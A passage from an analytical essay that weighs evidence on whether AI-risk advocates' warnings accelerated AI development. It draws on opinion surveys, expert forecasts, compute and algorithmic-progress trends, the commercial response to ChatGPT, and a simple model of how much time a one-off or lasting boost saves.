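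Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented policies with randomly chosen features and asked which they preferred, a method that makes it harder to steer the answer. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy that put safety first than one that put innovation first, though the difference was not statistically significant in China. The United States and China, which would have to agree on any pause, were the least keen on international rules. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones.

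Perceived risk is one of the best predictors of support for restraint. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in American data from 2023 that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing it down or banning advanced systems. People who trusted the government were also more likely to support these measures, and people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. If warnings raise perceived risk, as the experiments suggest, they probably also increase support for slowing down to some extent. But these findings are correlations, and people who already dislike AI may answer every question about it negatively.

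In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including America and China, about six military uses of AI. People who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of these uses, though the researchers had expected the opposite. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may see a dangerous technology as a strategic necessity. OpenAI's founders reasoned this way about Google, and Vance did about China. Of all the survey results, this one best fits the charge that advocates' warnings sped up the race. But it doesn't show that fear of AI causes support for military AI, because people who believe AI is very powerful could rate both its risks and its military value highly. And when Zhang and Dafoe gave a warning to randomly chosen people, support for military AI fell slightly or stayed the same.

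### The people who decide

No published experiment appears to have tested warnings or race talk on national officials, technology executives or investors. The closest is a randomised experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which asked AI researchers to imagine that they worked for a company and had come to believe its most advanced model had experiences of its own. Support for the project was 54% among researchers given no further information and 22% among those who read that it had no safeguards. So researchers can react strongly to news of carelessness, at least in an imagined case where objecting has no consequences for them.

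Surveys suggest that people closer to the decisions are less cautious than the public. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed 120 AI researchers and 400 American voters for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). The researchers were less worried than the voters and less inclined to slow AI down, but the survey had been sent to 8,000 researchers, so the few who replied may not be typical. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and professional jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than others did.

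Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties and towns in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later. Support for regulating AI rose over that year, and among Republicans it went from a minority to a majority. ChatGPT and the pause letter both came out between the surveys, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction while officials were still answering the second one, so the results can't separate the effect of the product from that of the warnings. Local officials also don't buy missiles or chips, and many said they did not expect to make decisions about AI.

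There are good reasons to doubt that results from the public apply to founders and cabinet members. Most of those people have heard the arguments many times, and at Harvard the arguments changed newcomers' views far more than experts'. An executive who slows down may lose customers, and an official may be blamed if China pulls ahead, but survey participants face neither risk.

Averages also hide rare reactions. If a book inspired one reader in 10,000 to start an AI company and left the rest unmoved, an experiment as large as Hoes and Gilardi's might include one such reader and would still find no effect. The charge against the advocates is mostly about a handful of unusual people, so no survey of ordinary size can test it. The experiments are better evidence on whether warnings make voters demand a race, and so far they suggest that warnings do not.

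### What moved the forecasts

Warnings might also have changed when people expect powerful AI. Katja Grace and her colleagues have surveyed AI researchers several times about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2061. In 2022, after six years of much growth in risk advocacy, the 50% date was 2060. By autumn 2023, it was 13 years earlier, at 2047.

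ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open letters of 2023 all came out between the last two surveys. The researchers' answers about danger help to separate the effects of the models from those of the letters. In all three surveys, the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. That figure would probably have risen if the letters had persuaded many researchers, so it seems more likely that the new models surprised them.

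Hinton and Bengio also seem to have been influenced more by the models than by arguments about AI risk, which both had known for years. In 2023, after seeing what the new language models could do, Hinton changed his estimate of when AI would be smarter than people from 30 to 50 years away to 5 to 20 years away, and Bengio arrived at a similar range. Essays may have affected people outside the field more, since readers in Washington or on Wall Street had less chance to judge the models themselves.

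The Forecasting Research Institute published newer dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its panel estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) said 2047.

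This does not mean that experts have become more sceptical since 2023, because the institute asked about a different milestone. Its milestone is easier in one way, because it leaves out physical work, and harder in another, because AI has to beat the best tenth of professionals, not just the typical one. Such differences in wording can change the answers a lot. In 2023 the researchers Grace surveyed gave an even chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but put the same chance for every job at 2116. The institute's dates do suggest that the essays had limited influence on expert opinion. "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027" had both pointed to dates around 2027, and a year or two later the panel's medians were still at least 20 years beyond that.

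### Who was right, and who acted

Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

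Todd had reason to welcome this result because he co-founded 80,000 Hours, which has long told people to take fast progress seriously. But his own forecast was among those that fell short, and the revenue and test scores are easy to check. These figures make it harder to dismiss the advocates' talk of rapid progress as hype, though they can't show whether company leaders forecast well because they understood the technology, had seen unreleased models, or were spending billions of dollars to make their predictions come true.

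A forecast that advanced AI will arrive soon has little effect if the person who holds it can't act on it. In GovAI's 2018 survey, the typical American gave roughly even odds that machines would outperform the median human at almost all economically important tasks within ten years. AI researchers at the time gave a much later date. Yet only 31% of Americans surveyed supported developing such machines and only 27% opposed it, while most of the rest were neutral or did not know.

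The clearest changes in behavior were among people inside the field, who reacted in opposite ways. Anthropic's founders hurried to start a company because they expected rapid progress. Hinton left Google to warn people, and Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, later asked the whole industry to slow down. Both reactions are consistent with Abraham and colleagues' model, but nobody has yet measured which is more common among the people who run AI companies.

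## Whether AI progress sped up as warnings spread

Nobody can observe how fast AI would have improved without the warnings, but researchers measure how much computing power companies put into their models, what it costs and what the models can do. When one of these starts to grow faster, only warnings that came before the change could have contributed to it.

### Computing power and the money for it

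Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found that the training compute of notable AI systems had doubled about every 20 months until 2010 and about every six months since. Researchers had begun to train neural networks on graphics chips, and in 2012 AlexNet, the image-recognition network from Hinton's group, showed how well this worked. Risk advocates were then few and had little influence over spending on hardware.

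*Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, puts growth for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of fourfold to sixfold. A single rate describes the whole period, even though it includes ChatGPT's release, the open letters of 2023 and "Situational Awareness".

But warnings could have helped sustain even steady growth in training compute. The cost of training a frontier model rises 3.5-fold a year, while the chip performance a dollar buys rises about 1.5-fold. Together, these increase compute a little over fivefold a year, so most of the growth comes from companies spending more. At that rate, a company that spent $5 million on a training run in 2020 would spend about $2.6 billion on one in 2025. People had to approve each increase, and if investors had lost interest in 2023, growth would have slowed.

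Growth in the supply of chips did change pace. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity companies added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out and Nvidia's H100 chip became available. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Growth slowed while talk of a race with China was spreading in Washington, although companies still added far more capacity each year than the year before. Total AI capital spending is now approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

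The supply of chips surged, but the largest training runs did not grow to match. Much of the new capacity probably went to serving customers and to companies outside the leading laboratories, so it may have increased competitive pressure more than it sped up progress in the best models.

### Better algorithms

Companies also learn to get more out of the same chips. To measure this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) first puts 179 models on one scale, using their results on 38 tests. Each model gets a capability, C, and each test gets a difficulty, D. A model's expected score on a test depends on C − D, and is 50% when the two are equal. This lets researchers compare models that never took the same test.

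Ho and colleagues then looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained several sizes of model in each generation with the same recipe, so comparing them shows how much capability rises with compute alone. Frontier models improved more than their extra compute would explain, and the remainder implies that the compute needed for a given capability level falls about sixfold a year. The estimates varied widely across the three generations, though, with a range from 1, which would mean no progress in algorithms, to 50.

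Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), gives algorithms an even larger role, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26.

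Kaplan's evidence includes pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before it is trained to solve problems and follow instructions. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a summary of the article by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on a broad index of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. The difference came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting things right. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored 137.

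IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude. If so, some of the progress that published estimates attribute to compute may have come from algorithms.

### When the models started improving faster

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method as Ho and colleagues, rescaled so that GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023. The best model of February 2024, Claude 3 Opus, scored less than half a point more, according to Epoch AI. So measured capability hardly moved in the year of the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. (The scores have margins of error of several points, so there may have been some progress that the index missed.)

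Progress then sped up. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the top score has risen by 14 points a year. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that progress became 1.95 times as fast from April 2024. But when they tested their method on synthetic data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

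Other measures give the finding more support. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four, and progress on three sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. One of the three was the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. But all three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning therefore works best. The fourth, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts at each, showed no acceleration.

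Anthropic's own progress may have sped up later. METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company's research and found that its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence METR considered most informative, which Anthropic removed.

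Two critics doubt that AI deserves so much of the credit. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half after counting the extra computing power that Anthropic probably gave its researchers for experiments. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that progress in OpenAI's models roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and progress in Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later.

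### Two lists of dates

| When growth changed | What changed | Warnings before or during the change | Technical and commercial events |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2010 to 2012 | Training compute began to double every 6 months, not every 20 | Conferences and blogs with a small audience | Neural networks on graphics chips; AlexNet (2012) |
| Late 2015 | A few companies began to use 10 to 100 times the usual compute | *Superintelligence* (2014); Puerto Rico open letter (January 2015) | AlphaGo (2015 and 2016) |
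| 2023 | New chip capacity grew about sixfold in a year | Pause letter and extinction statement (March and May 2023) | ChatGPT (November 2022); GPT-4 (March 2023) |
| April to September 2024 | Frontier capability began to rise about twice as fast | The 2023 letters; "Situational Awareness" (June 2024) | First reasoning models (September 2024) |
| October 2025 | Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast | "AI 2027" (April 2025) | Reinforcement learning at scale; AI that writes code |

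Every row has a technical or commercial event that would explain the change without the warnings. The dates also weaken the case for blaming the 2024 change on "Situational Awareness", the best-known essay about a race. It appeared three months before o1, and OpenAI must have been working on o1 well before the essay came out.

The change in late 2015 best fits the charge that the advocates sped up the race. It came about a year after Bostrom's book, and Sevilla and colleagues date it from DeepMind's AlphaGo. Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind find its first large investor, but by 2015 Google owned DeepMind and supplied the chips. The change came too early for OpenAI to have caused it, since AlphaGo beat its first professional opponent two months before OpenAI launched.

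The table has only five rows, and since 2023 the warnings have come so often that any change would follow one of them within about a year. Delays also make it harder to match changes to warnings. A very large data centre takes about two years to build, so money that investors promised in 2023 might affect the models of 2025.

Nearly every leading language model now uses the transformer, but none of the changes in the table dates from 2017, when it was introduced, or from 2020, when GPT-3 was released. If such important advances produced no clear change in the trend, a warning could also have affected progress without producing one.

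Warnings may also have sped up AI progress through companies founded years earlier. OpenAI's founders started it partly out of fear of AI and of Google, and it released the first reasoning models. Without OpenAI, the acceleration of 2024 might have come later, but probably not much later. Google researchers had shown in January 2022 that language models solve harder problems when they write out their steps, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months after OpenAI did.

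### What ChatGPT did to Google and Microsoft

Competitive pressure rose most visibly after a product launch, the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Google had built a capable chatbot by 2021 but would not release it to the public, partly because it made things up and could be offensive. Two of the engineers behind it left that year to start their own company.

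Within three weeks Google's managers had declared a "code red", the *New York Times* reported. Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin, who had given up their daily roles in 2019, came back for meetings about the response. A company presentation described plans to unveil more than 20 AI products in 2023, speed up ethical reviews and reconsider how much risk Google would accept. In February Google announced a chatbot, Bard, with an advertisement that contained a factual error, and its parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In April Bloomberg reported that the head of Google's AI governance group had overruled colleagues who thought Bard was not ready. She said the decision had not been hers alone.

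In January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion, and in February it added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine. Nadella told an interviewer that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance. In March the company dismissed the rest of a team that had worked on the ethics of its AI products. According to the newsletter Platformer, a Microsoft executive had told that team the previous autumn that the company's leaders were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's models to customers fast. Microsoft was therefore already in a hurry before ChatGPT's success added to the pressure.

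Google earned about $162 billion from search advertising in 2022, more than half of its parent company's revenue. OpenAI may owe its existence to warnings about AI, but ChatGPT alarmed Google because people liked using it and it answered their questions without showing them a page of links. An executive who thought superintelligence was nonsense would still have had to respond. The threat was plain, the response was fast, and reports describe executives worrying about search, which makes this the strongest evidence that the pressure on these companies was commercial.

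The industry was also ready to grow. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* points out that before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, vast amounts of text had been digitized, and most office work was done on computers. Customers then paid for the results, and revenue at the frontier companies grew about threefold in 2024 and nearly fivefold in 2025, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

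### How much time a push can save

Suppose AI reaches some capability once effective compute (training compute combined with better algorithms) passes a fixed threshold T. If effective compute is E today and grows g-fold a year, it will be E × g^t after t years, so it reaches T when t = ln(T/E) / ln g. A one-off increase that multiplies E by m brings that date forward by ln m / ln g years, however far away the threshold is.

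Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make models about three times cheaper to develop each year, which is a lower figure than Ho and colleagues give. The table combines both figures with the range for training compute, and its last two rows use the lowest and highest values.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute (g) | Time saved by a doubling | Time saved by a tenfold boost |
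|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 12× | 3.3 months | 11 months |
| 5× | 3× | 15× | 3.1 months | 10 months |
| 5× | 6× | 30× | 2.4 months | 8 months |
| 4× | 1× | 4× | 6 months | 20 months |
| 6× | 50× | 300× | 1.5 months | 5 months |

Ho and colleagues' results allow a rough check of the table's third row. On their scale, frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year, and multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168 units. Effective compute must therefore grow by a factor of e^(0.55/0.168), or about 26, a year, which is close to the figure in the table.

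These figures make it hard to believe that one investment or one essay brought AI forward by years. To bring it forward by even one year, an investment or essay would have to multiply effective compute by g, which is at least 12 on most of these estimates. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT attracted extra money worth 2% to 5% of all AI investment in 2023. If effective compute rose in proportion, that would have brought AI forward by three to seven days at g = 12, a little less than the one or two weeks Christiano thought possible. For ChatGPT to have brought AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, as Habryka estimated, it would have had to multiply effective compute by 1.5 to 2.1.

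The formula probably understates the effect of extra chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help large models a great deal but small ones only a little. A company with more compute may therefore also get more out of its algorithms.

A lasting rise in the growth rate eventually matters more than a single boost because it compounds. If g rises from 12-fold to 15-fold a year and stays there, effective compute is 25% higher than it would have been after one year, 56% higher after two and about nine times as high after ten. The wait for any threshold shrinks by 8%, so a capability two years away arrives two months early and one ten years away arrives ten months early. A one-off doubling would save 3.3 months in both cases.

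How far ahead an early push leaves the field also depends on why growth later sped up. By Ho and colleagues' figures, effective compute grew about eightfold a year before April 2024 and about 60-fold a year afterwards. At the earlier rate, a push in 2023 that doubled effective compute put the field four months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If the later acceleration came from discoveries that would have arrived on the same date anyway, that lead has shrunk to two months, because effective compute now doubles in about two months. But if better models themselves speed up research, as METR believes they do at Anthropic, later advances also come earlier, and the lead is still four months.

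OpenAI's effort to scale up language models is the best candidate for a lasting push connected to the advocates. Several safety-minded researchers there worked on GPT-3 and the scaling laws. Training compute has doubled every six months since 2010, which is fourfold growth a year, while for frontier language models it has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If OpenAI's work caused all of that increase, and efficiency grew threefold a year throughout, then without that work g would have been 12 instead of 15, and the models of late 2026 would have arrived about six and a half months later. But the two growth rates describe different sets of models, and the range for the recent one starts at fourfold, so there may have been no increase.
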